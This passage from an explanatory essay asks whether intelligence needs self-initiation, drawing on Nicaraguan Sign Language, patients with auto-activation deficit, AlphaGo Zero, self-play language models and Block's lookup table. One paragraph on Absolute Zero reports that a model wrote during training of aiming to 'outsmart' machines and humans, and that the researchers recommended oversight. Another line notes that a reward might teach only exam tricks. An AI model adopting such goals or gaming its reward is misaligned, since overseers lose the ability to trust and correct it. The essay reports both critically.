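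A better test would add a second camera on a shelf in the same room. Both cameras would record the same conversation, but only one would follow the child's head. If a network learned just as well from the shelf camera's footage, the child's choice of where to look would not matter much for the network's learning. The adults would still be responding to the child, though. Only a yoked design could remove that influence, for instance by playing one child the speech that adults had addressed to another.

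### Nicaraguan Sign Language

The learners in all these studies acquired a language that already existed, whereas deaf children in Nicaragua helped to create one. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up in hearing families, had little contact with each other, and communicated with gestures they had worked out at home. In 1977, about 50 deaf children came together at a new school in Managua. Their teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, but the children began to sign to one another. Each year younger children arrived, learned this signing from the older ones and changed it.

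In *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek measured one of the changes. They studied 30 deaf signers: ten who had joined the community before 1984, ten between 1984 and 1993, and ten after 1993. All had started signing by the age of six. Each watched a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and wobbles down a steep street, then retold the story. Ten hearing Nicaraguans retold it in Spanish so that the researchers could compare their gestures with the deaf participants' signs.

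The cat's movement has a manner (wobbling or rolling) and a path (downwards). The hearing speakers showed both at once by wobbling a hand as they moved it down. The first group of signers usually did this too, though they sometimes used one sign for the manner and another for the path. The two later groups usually used separate signs, one after the other. Separate signs depict the event less faithfully, since the cat wobbles and descends at the same time, but they are more useful as language because a signer can combine the sign for rolling with "up", "down" or "across".

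The later children therefore turned an occasional pattern in the signing they saw into the usual one. A network that only matched the frequencies in its data would not have done that, although one with an inductive bias towards reusable parts might. Senghas and colleagues attribute the change to children learning by breaking what they see into parts and recombining them. If that is right, the children added structure to their language without trying to improve it. Their agency was more obvious in what they used the language for, since nobody had told them to talk to each other.

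They also depended heavily on other people. The first children brought gestures from hearing homes, and later children built on the signing of older pupils. Deaf children who grow up without other signers also invent gestures and combine them in regular ways, but they don't arrive at a full language by themselves. The first group, who were adults by the time of the study, had not adopted all the changes that younger signers had made. The language grew because new children kept joining a community that already signed. Self-bootstrapping describes that community better than it describes any one child, who learned most of her signs from others and whose own changes lasted only if other children adopted them.

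## Patients who stop initiating but still think when asked

Small injuries deep in the brain can stop an adult from initiating most activities while leaving most of her intelligence intact. These patients may sit in a chair all day doing nothing, but if someone asks them a question or deals them a hand of cards, they often do as well as they did before the injury. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first such patient in 1981 and called the condition loss of psychic self-activation, also known as auto-activation deficit or athymhormia. It is a more direct test of the role of agency than the kitten carousel, because these patients mostly don't try to do things, whereas a carried kitten could still try to go somewhere.

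### A wasp sting

The first patient was a healthy young man until a wasp stung him in 1968 and he developed a brain disease. Laplane's report, *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981), describes dead tissue in the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells that help start and control movement. The man had mild involuntary movements, strong compulsions and a "mental vacuum", but his intellect was almost normal.

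*Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) quotes a later account by Laplane and his colleague Bruno Dubois of a businessman stung by a wasp, who was probably the same man. He did almost nothing all day and showed no interest in anybody. Eventually he could buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television, but he remained inactive unless other people stimulated him. When they did, he could play high-level bridge. Bridge is a fair test of the ability to solve new problems, because every deal is different and players have to work out who holds the cards they can't see.

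Two other patients in the same account got stuck partway through ordinary actions. One lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth. When someone asked, he said he was waiting for a light. Another stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move.

The patients often say they think about nothing between prompts. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study of 13 people who could sit silent for hours and frequently reported a blank mind, but could often do maths, sing a song or recall memories when asked. Nobody can check such reports directly, and a patient might have had thoughts and forgotten them, though this is less likely in patients whose memory is otherwise good.

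### A professor who waited for the first question

The neurologist Michel Habib gives fuller case histories in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004). One patient, a 60-year-old university professor, used to start work at three in the morning. Tiny strokes damaged the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain, and within weeks he lost nearly all his drive. He said that he got up and ate only because he ought to. In more than seven years of appointments, he never started a conversation. He sat facing the examiner, silent and motionless, until he was asked the first question, and then usually answered briefly and very appropriately.

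Habib describes two similar men, one of them from another team's report:

| Patient | Damage, on both sides of the brain | Left alone | When someone set a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, 60 | Caudate nucleus | Sat without moving or speaking | High intellectual level and intact memory, but failed a card-sorting test |
| Retired police officer, 64 | Caudate nucleus | Made no plans and didn't ask for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating | Normal results, except moderate difficulty on two tests of frontal lobe function |
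| Travelling salesman, 58 | Thalamus, a relay to the cortex | Stayed in bed or in an armchair all day | Early problems with memory and abstract reasoning, which disappeared over 12 months |

The professor failed only one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test, but did very badly on it. In this test, a person sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The examiner doesn't state the sorting rule, only whether each choice is right. After 50 tries the professor had not found the first rule. The police officer also had trouble with this test.

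Card sorting leaves more to the patient than most tests do, because the examiner sets the goal but the patient has to think of possible rules. So the professor may have had trouble producing ideas even when given a task. Alternatively, his strokes may have damaged a separate system for trying out rules and dropping the wrong ones. The salesman's recovery favours the second explanation. His reasoning returned to normal within a year but his inertia didn't change, so one fault probably didn't cause both problems.

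### Few patients, and not all alike

Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, reported three patients with normal intellectual capacities. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients, also with preserved intellect, although two had some general shrinkage of the brain. Scans of seven of the eight showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning. Some patients may appear in both reports.

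*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that problems with planning and mental control often accompany the condition, though some patients have no cognitive problems. *Disrupted auto activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* describes a patient who had such problems after strokes and also confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive. Damage to the basal ganglia does not always remove initiative. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* reports a marked loss of drive in 28% of cases with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of cases with damage to the neighbouring lentiform nucleus.

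Neurologists also tend to publish striking cases. Someone who lost initiative and intelligence together might just get a diagnosis of dementia. So these reports show that intelligence sometimes survives, but not how often. Small losses are also harder to detect from them than large ones. Habib gives no IQ score for the professor from before or after his strokes, and a very able man could lose a good deal of his ability and still seem highly intelligent.

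### Paralysis, depression and locked-in syndrome

These patients are not paralysed. The professor moved rather slowly, but he could walk into a board meeting and sit through it without speaking. Most don't seem depressed either. Habib found no sadness, anxiety or negative thoughts in the professor or the police officer. A 70-year-old teacher in Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* said her nephew's death was tragic and would once have devastated her, but was now "not such a big deal". Doctors can easily miss the difference between this condition and depression. Habib cites a survey in which fewer than half of British neurologists and psychiatrists thought that disorders of drive were distinct from depression.

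Locked-in syndrome is nearly the reverse of the condition of Habib's professor, who could move but hardly ever began anything. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves a person awake and able to think but unable to move anything except, typically, the eyes. In this state, the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir on his own initiative, blinking to choose letters as an assistant recited the alphabet.

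A more severe loss of drive, called akinetic mutism, is harder to distinguish from locked-in syndrome because the patient hardly moves or speaks. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that patients with akinetic mutism may still swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone. Some neurologists have regarded milder losses of initiative as a lesser form of this condition, and *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* reports it after strokes in the pallidum, the part of the basal ganglia most often damaged in Laplane's patients. If a patient doesn't respond to questions at all, a test can't show whether intelligence remains. The argument about initiative therefore depends on less severely affected patients, who rarely start anything but do respond.

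### Why a request can work

Habib attributes the condition to a break in a loop that runs from the frontal cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. He thinks this loop turns feelings into action, and that damage to it on both sides of the brain removes the drive to act. One of his patients had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus but developed symptoms only several years later, when a second stroke damaged the frontal connections on the left.

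Laplane thought instead that the basal ganglia activate the frontal cortex more generally. On either account, the brain systems that start thought are at least partly separate from those that do the reasoning. Scientific American adds that speech can reach the frontal lobe through the brain's language areas, which would explain why patients respond to a spoken request but not to hunger.

### The argument from these patients

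If self-initiation were a constitutive part of intelligence, people who lost it would lose intelligence as well. The argument against this has three steps:

1. Patients with auto-activation deficit have lost most of their self-initiation.
2. Some of them still solve a wide range of problems, including new ones, when someone asks them to.
3. So self-initiation is not part of the capacity to solve problems.

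The first step is limited to "most" because the loss is incomplete. The professor forced himself out of bed in the morning and did some teaching out of routine. Some patients also do a great deal unprompted. One of Laplane's patients felt compelled to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and a patient described in Scientific American couldn't stop counting ceiling tiles. Someone could therefore argue that a little initiative remains and that intelligence needs only a little. But the professor's initiative fell dramatically while most of his measured abilities stayed high, which is hard to explain if initiative is part of intelligence. The counting also shows that activity can be entirely self-initiated without being intelligent.

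Applying this argument to machines is an inference that goes beyond these case reports. If the inference holds, waiting for a prompt is not in itself a reason to call a language model unintelligent.

### Prompted thinking still has a goal

The argument concerns self-initiation, which is only one part of agency. A bridge player who joins a game because his friends asked him still exercises agency when he tries to win tricks and changes his plan after an opponent plays an unexpected card. The patients' preserved intelligence therefore doesn't show that intelligence can exist without any agency.

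Mr M, the patient in the title of the Scientific American article, dived into his pool, took a few strokes and stopped. He knew that he was drowning and that a few strong kicks would bring him to the surface, but he didn't kick until he saw his daughter coming to save him. In terms of Chai and Railton's profile of agency, he could still represent his situation and predict what an action would achieve, but he had lost the ability to start the action.

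A person can also have goals without starting to act on them. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. Laplane's typical patients had no projects for the future at all. If they really had no goals of their own and still reasoned well towards goals others gave them, then forming one's own goals isn't part of reasoning well either. This conclusion is less certain than the one about initiative, because a patient who cooperates with an examiner has presumably adopted the examiner's goal.

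Scientific American reports that patients pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue. A team in Marseille likewise found that patients performed an activity correctly while outside stimulation lasted but tended to stop without it. Habib adds that even a prompt sometimes fails. Patients who pass these tests therefore produce the answers themselves but rely on the examiner to set the task, get them started and largely keep them going.

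### Problems that nobody sets

In daily life, these patients rarely have someone to prompt them with questions. The youngest of the Marseille patients was a woman of 19 whose parents left her on a bench in a village square one morning to rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she lay under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she didn't move as the shade shifted. The problem was easy, and she could very likely have said what to do if someone had asked.

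Whether she was less intelligent than before depends on the definition. If intelligence is a capacity, she still had it but wasn't using it, much as someone asleep still knows French. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a large loss of initiative is a loss of intelligence, because someone who stays on the bench scores badly in every environment that rewards getting up, whatever she could have worked out. The capacity definition fits ordinary usage better, since people who knew the bridge player probably wouldn't say he became less intelligent whenever his friends went home.

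But noticing that something needs solving may itself be an intellectual ability, and standard tests hardly measure it. A scientist, for example, has to find a question before she can answer it. A patient who answers every question well but never thinks of any herself has lost an ability that matters in research, and the cause may not be only a lack of energy.

Researchers could measure this by leaving people alone in a place that offers things to do. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy in Frontotemporal Dementia* describes a study in which people with a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes spent time in a room containing their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. They explored it less than expected. Researchers could hide a few problems in a similar room, such as a clock that is wrong, and afterwards ask people with auto-activation deficit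 what they noticed. Their answers could show whether they notice problems and ignore them or don't notice them at all.

### Abilities acquired before the injury

All these patients grew up as ordinary agents. The professor spent decades choosing what to read and which questions to work on before his strokes, and the bridge player had presumably learned bridge because he liked it. The men may have needed self-initiation to acquire these abilities, even though they no longer needed it to use them. Similarly, Hein's cats needed eye movements to learn to guide themselves by sight, but not to continue doing so.

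Patients can still learn some new material. They pass memory tests, which require such learning, if someone presents the material and keeps them at it. Learning is harder outside the test room. The review of initiation problems after brain injury reports that a lack of drive interferes with learning ways to cope and with using skills from rehabilitation.

If Dickens and Flynn are right that people maintain their abilities partly by seeking out demanding activities, a patient who stops seeking them should slowly do worse on tests. The case reports can't settle this. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits* says that initiative doesn't significantly recover over the years and that some patients clearly deteriorate, but further disease alone could cause a decline.

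Testing whether intelligence needs self-initiation to develop would require following a child who had this condition from birth. Children with spinal muscular atrophy don't provide that test, because they couldn't crawl but still asked for the toys they wanted. A child without initiative would ask for nothing, and adults would have to prompt every game and every word. If she still grew up to solve new problems, self-initiation would at most help intelligence develop.

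## AlphaGo Zero and systems that make their own training data

Some AI systems produce most of the examples they learn from. The best-known is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Lee, learned partly from the moves of human experts. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then removed the human games altogether. Their method has six steps:

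1. Engineers program the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner.
2. A network with random weights takes in the board and the latest moves. It gives a probability for each possible next move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
3. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined yet, and the network then evaluates that position.
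4. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the results of the search and its forecast moves closer to the actual outcome.
6. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it produces the next games, 25,000 at a time.

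Most of the improvement starts in the third step. Each simulation chooses the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average forecast after that move so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising to the network but that the search has hardly explored. Suppose there are three legal moves, $c$ is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations:

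| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average forecast | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 10% | 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 30% | 16 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The search tries B next, although the network considered it the least likely move. If B keeps turning out well, the search might finish with 400 visits to A, 1,000 to B and 200 to C. Those counts give new probabilities of 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%, and the network trains towards them. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

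$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Here $v$ is the network's forecast of the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network's probabilities are $p$, and those from the search are $\pi$. In the example, the second part is 1.72 before training and would fall to 0.90 if $p$ matched $\pi$ exactly.

A network with random weights makes worthless forecasts at first. But every finished game has a winner, so the network can begin by learning to judge positions near the end. The search can then use those judgements a few moves earlier, and the network gradually learns to judge earlier positions too. The program also mixes random noise into the probabilities for the first move of each search, so it may try any move. Turing had recommended a random element for his child machine for much the same purpose.

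### A hundred games to nothing

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee and won all of them.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so its 100–0 score can't be credited only to learning without human games. For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

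A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten the strongest human professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same design and learning method as Zero, but it was first trained on human games and used features that engineers had written by hand.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and came to prefer some variations that experts hadn't known. "Ladders", long chases that can cross the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them much later.

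Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, which applied a similar but more general method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Earlier chess programs had also reached superhuman strength, but engineers had tuned them closely to chess. AlphaZero's learning procedure is more general than Deep Blue's programming, though each trained copy still plays only one game.

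### What the engineers built in

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

These are innate algorithms ($a$), innate formats for representing things ($r$), innate knowledge ($k$) and experience ($e$). In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be very small. AlphaGo Zero had considerably more than that:

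- The tree search was part of the program from the start.
- So were the rules and the layout of the board.
- The network was convolutional, so it could recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the grid.
- The program treated rotated and mirrored positions as equivalent, which is correct for Go. The chess version left this out because a chess position changes its meaning when someone rotates the board.

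Marcus pointed out that an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had started with only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. He inferred that AlphaGo Zero's additional structure explained part of its strength.

Silver and colleagues' measurements support him. They rated the programs on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The full program reached 5,185, but its network alone, choosing moves without search, reached only 3,055. The network's design mattered too. When they trained several networks on the same recorded games, the new design scored about 1,200 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's.

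So a system can learn without human examples and still depend on outside input. But the inputs that Marcus lists don't include advice on which moves are good. The program played at random on the first day and won 100 games in a row on the third. The search, the rules and the grid stayed the same over that time, but the network's weights changed because of games the program played against itself. By playing those games, the program did the computation that Zador's one-page instruction for Go leaves undone.

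Later work also removed part of what Marcus considered innate. Dupoux and colleagues cite MuZero, a 2020 program that learned its own simulation of Go and of video games, so it could look ahead without programmed rules. It still planned by searching, which fits Marcus's view that a learner must start with good algorithms.

Marcus also rejected the argument that evolution is a slow form of learning and that innate structure is therefore learned. If all change over time counts as learning, he wrote, then rock formations are a product of learning too. He regards evolution as a way of building knowledge in, and therefore not as an alternative to built-in knowledge.

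A person who takes up Go also gets the rules from someone else, and usually has a teacher or books, but she needs far less practice. At ten games a day, it would take her more than 1,300 years to play AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero would therefore score much lower on Chollet's formula, which divides by experience, than its results suggest.

AlphaGo Zero is nevertheless a clear case of self-bootstrapping within one game. Its own moves determined which positions it learned from, and its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. But the networks in the design comparison learned from a fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's recorded games, which they had not played, so they were as passive during training as the networks trained on views of the chick's chamber. Silver and colleagues were comparing designs, so they didn't measure how much a network loses by not playing the games itself.

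### Language models that set their own problems

Go has a winner, but most subjects have no rule that settles whether an answer is good. Computer programs are an exception because a computer can run them and check the output. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to train language models on problems that the models wrote themselves. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing:

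1. The model writes a short program and an input for it, after seeing some of its own earlier examples. The researchers supplied one example to start with, a program that returns whatever someone gives it, and they say that even this was unnecessary.
2. Python, the programming language, runs the program. The system rejects it if it fails, uses forbidden functions or gives different results when run twice.
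3. The same model then tries to work out the missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to solve problems better and also to set better ones.

For setting a problem that the model solves in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the reward is

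$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for setting a problem is 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts and 0.125 if it solves it seven times. The reward is zero for problems that the model always or never solves. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

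They tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems written by people. Qwen2.5-7B is a general language model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder is a version with more training on code:

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The developer's standard training to follow instructions | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
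| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 maths problems chosen by people | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Problems it set itself | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 coding problems chosen by people | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Problems it set itself | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The last row shows the best result among models of this size in the paper's comparison, 1.8 points above the previous best. But the advantage depended on the starting model. When training started from the general version, problems chosen by people led to a higher average score than problems the model set itself.

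Learning to set problems contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues had the general model set problems but trained it only to solve them, its average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, and the model kept about 80% of the gain from training. Variety mattered more. The average fell to 43.8 when the model couldn't see its own earlier examples, and to 43.3 when it had only one of the three kinds of problem.

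"Absolute zero" describes only this second stage of training. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, whereas these models had already trained on vast amounts of human-written text, including code and mathematics. One of the other starting models, a version of Llama 3, once wrote during its training that the aim was to "outsmart" groups of "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend oversight. The sentence is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that the model had formed a goal of its own, since its pretraining text presumably contained many stories about scheming machines.

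Several successors apply the same idea where something other than Python can check the answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write optimisation problems together with code that calls a mathematical solver. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one copy of a model to write questions and another to answer them using a search engine. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) draws its questions from an existing knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related, and hides the names that the answering model has to find. These systems don't need human-written questions, but they still depend on a solver, searched documents and a database that people made.

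*G-Zero* (2026) goes further and drops the outside check, so that a model can practise open-ended tasks such as writing. One part of the system looks for the model's blind spots and gives hints, and the other learns to do without the hints. The paper concludes that models can improve using "only intrinsic feedback", independently of human ground truth. Even if the improvement is real, the claim of independence is too strong, because whatever the model uses to judge good writing came from human text. *J-Zero* (2026), a similar system, adds a judge to the roles of setting and solving problems.

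### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning gives a pretrained model new abilities, rather than only making it use its existing ones more reliably. AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can add abilities, because its network started with random weights and no skill at Go. By contrast, nobody fully knows what a language model can already do after pretraining.

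One way to find out is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. Suppose it solves a problem in 5% of attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, of solving it at least once. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, an ordinary test with one attempt will show a large improvement, although the original model could already solve the problem. A problem that the trained model solves, and the original model never solves in thousands of attempts, would be better evidence of a new ability, though the original model's chance might still have been tiny rather than zero.

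Zhao and colleagues' main scores come from a single answer to each problem, so they can't settle the question. Some of the other results favour drawing out:

- The Coder model gained 15.2 points in maths by practising only on programs. It's hard to see how Python could have taught it mathematical facts that it didn't know.
- Models that started out more capable gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a Coder model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. A weaker Llama model gained 3.2.
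- The general model reached almost the same average by setting its own problems as it did through the developer's standard training, 46.8 compared with 46.7. That would be expected if both methods mainly made existing abilities usable, though it could also be a coincidence.

Someone who thinks reinforcement learning adds abilities can reply that careful step-by-step reasoning is also an ability, which the model may have learned by working through programs and then applied to maths. Zhao and colleagues saw the model test one input after another and correct itself. A larger model may also be a better learner, just as a student who knows more algebra gets more out of a calculus course.

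More recent work suggests that the problems a model sets itself eventually stop helping it improve unless it gets new material. *SPADE* (2026) mentions that the R-Zero system reached a plateau, and that another system kept improving past that level by drawing on pretraining text. This fits the view that a model working alone eventually learns all it can from what it already has. But a plateau could also come from problems that are too similar, and a better way of setting problems might get past it.

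AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, is a stronger case for new abilities. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written and then generated 100 million more, with software checking every step, so it produced most of the proofs it learned from. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The case for learning from experience

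David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can produce competence in many fields but probably can't take AI far beyond human ability in most of them, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing human data. AlphaProof is one of their main examples. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of one conversation at a time.

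Silver and Sutton's argument depends on where the score comes from. Developers often train language models with ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has tried it. A cook who only reads the recipe may reject a cake that would have tasted excellent. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the system can learn that the cook was wrong. Silver and Sutton call a score based on the actual result a grounded reward. They also argue that a system that learned to reason only from people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have needed experiments to learn otherwise.

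Users would choose the goals of these systems. A user might ask for better fitness, and the system would turn that into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the formula if the user was dissatisfied. The systems would also learn from contact with people. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but human company is part of that experience.

Finding a good score is harder than their examples suggest. A system that teaches Spanish and is rewarded for exam results might only teach tricks for passing exams. *Echo* (2026) points out that an agent in an open environment has no automatic way to tell whether its action achieved what the user wanted, and it relies on users' refinements instead. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) says that reinforcement learning remains very difficult for language agents in realistic settings, and proposes that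 agents learn from what happens after an action even when there is no score. For example, an agent that presses the wrong button and gets an error page has learned what the button does.

### Learning that engineers do for the machine

Dupoux and colleagues accept that AI needs to interact with the world, but they also object that people organise its learning. A toddler with a new toy can switch on her own between playing with it at random, watching another child and asking an adult. In current AI, engineers decide what a model learns from and when to move from one stage of training to the next. Dupoux and colleagues say that learning has been "outsourced" to human experts, and that a model learns essentially nothing once it is in use. The second claim applies to a model's weights. Silver and Sutton note that a system can also adapt to feedback within its current context without changing its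 weights, although this learning usually disappears when the conversation ends.

Dupoux and colleagues propose a remedy with three components. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they become better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. It can find patterns in huge amounts of data, but it cannot choose what data it needs next, and it has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting, as children do when they roll, crawl and fall over while learning to walk. It can find new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a clear measure of success.

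The two systems can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can predict an action's results, so System B doesn't have to try everything, and System B can turn the eyes or move the body to get System A better data. System M, the controller, switches between them in response to signals such as surprise and uncertainty. Language models already combine the kinds of learning in Systems A and B, but in a fixed order that engineers chose. They spend a long period predicting text, followed by a separate period of reinforcement learning.

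By this standard, AlphaGo Zero and the Absolute Zero models have taken over part of the engineers' work. AlphaGo Zero produces its own games and tests whether each new network is good enough to replace the last, and the Absolute Zero models choose problems at the edge of their ability. Engineers still designed both procedures. System M wouldn't remove that dependence entirely, because it would run its own learning with built-in rules it hadn't invented. The regress argument implies that every learner has this limit. Until someone builds System M, nobody can know whether it would learn more than a system that engineers manage.

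The following table compares these systems and proposals by who or what supplies each part of the learning:

| System | Starting state | Data | Goal | Check on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Engineers: networks and tree search | Human experts' games, then its own | Engineers: win at Go | Rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Engineers: random weights, board-shaped network, tree search | Its own games | Engineers: win at Go | Rules of Go |
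| AlphaZero | Engineers: a more general version of the same design | Its own games | Engineers: win at chess, shogi or Go | Rules of each game |
| AlphaProof | Engineers, with about 100,000 human proofs | About 100 million proofs of its own | Engineers: prove theorems | Proof-checking software |
| Absolute Zero | A language model pretrained on human text | Problems it sets itself | Engineers: set and solve useful problems | Python |
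| G-Zero | A pretrained language model | Tasks and hints it produces itself | Engineers: improve at open-ended tasks | The model's own feedback |
| Silver and Sutton's proposed agents | Engineers, possibly using human data | Results of their own actions | Users | Measurements of the world and users' reports |
| Dupoux and colleagues' proposed learner | A process modelled on evolution, set up by engineers | What it observes and what its actions reveal | Partly built-in drives such as curiosity | Its own prediction errors and the results of its actions |

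## Block's lookup table and Davidson's Swampman

AlphaGo Zero found its moves by playing, while a language model learns from text that people wrote. If two programs could do exactly the same things, it is unclear whether it would matter how each got its ability. Philosophers have explored this question with two imaginary cases. In one, people work out every answer in advance and store the answers in a machine. In the other, a fully capable mind, or what looks like one, appears by chance and has no past.

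### A machine with every reply on file

Ned Block, the philosopher who used earrings to explain heritability, described the machine in 1981. His target, as Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, was the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. His machine has that capacity for an hour, and it works as follows:

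1. Programmers list every series of sentences that two people could type in an hour. Typing speed is limited and there are only so many words, so the list is finite.
2. They keep the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
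4. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Suppose the interrogator has 20 turns of 50 words each and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. That makes 1,000 words in all, with $10^4$ possibilities for each, so the number of possible inputs is

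$$(10^4)^{20 \times 50} = 10^{4000}$$

Other estimates differ widely because they assume different conversations:

| Estimate | Conversation | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) | 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | $10^{400}$ |
| Block | 100 meaningful sentences of 20 words | $10^{1500}$ |
| The example above | 20 turns of 50 words | $10^{4000}$ |
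| McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* | About 50 turns of up to 500 characters | About $10^{17{,}500}$ |

The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. McDermott adds that its volume is about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than an atom, so even with one entry in each, the universe could not come close to holding the table.

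Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. Because the machine replies sensibly without being intelligent, Block inferred that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies, a view he called psychologism.

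### Source and process

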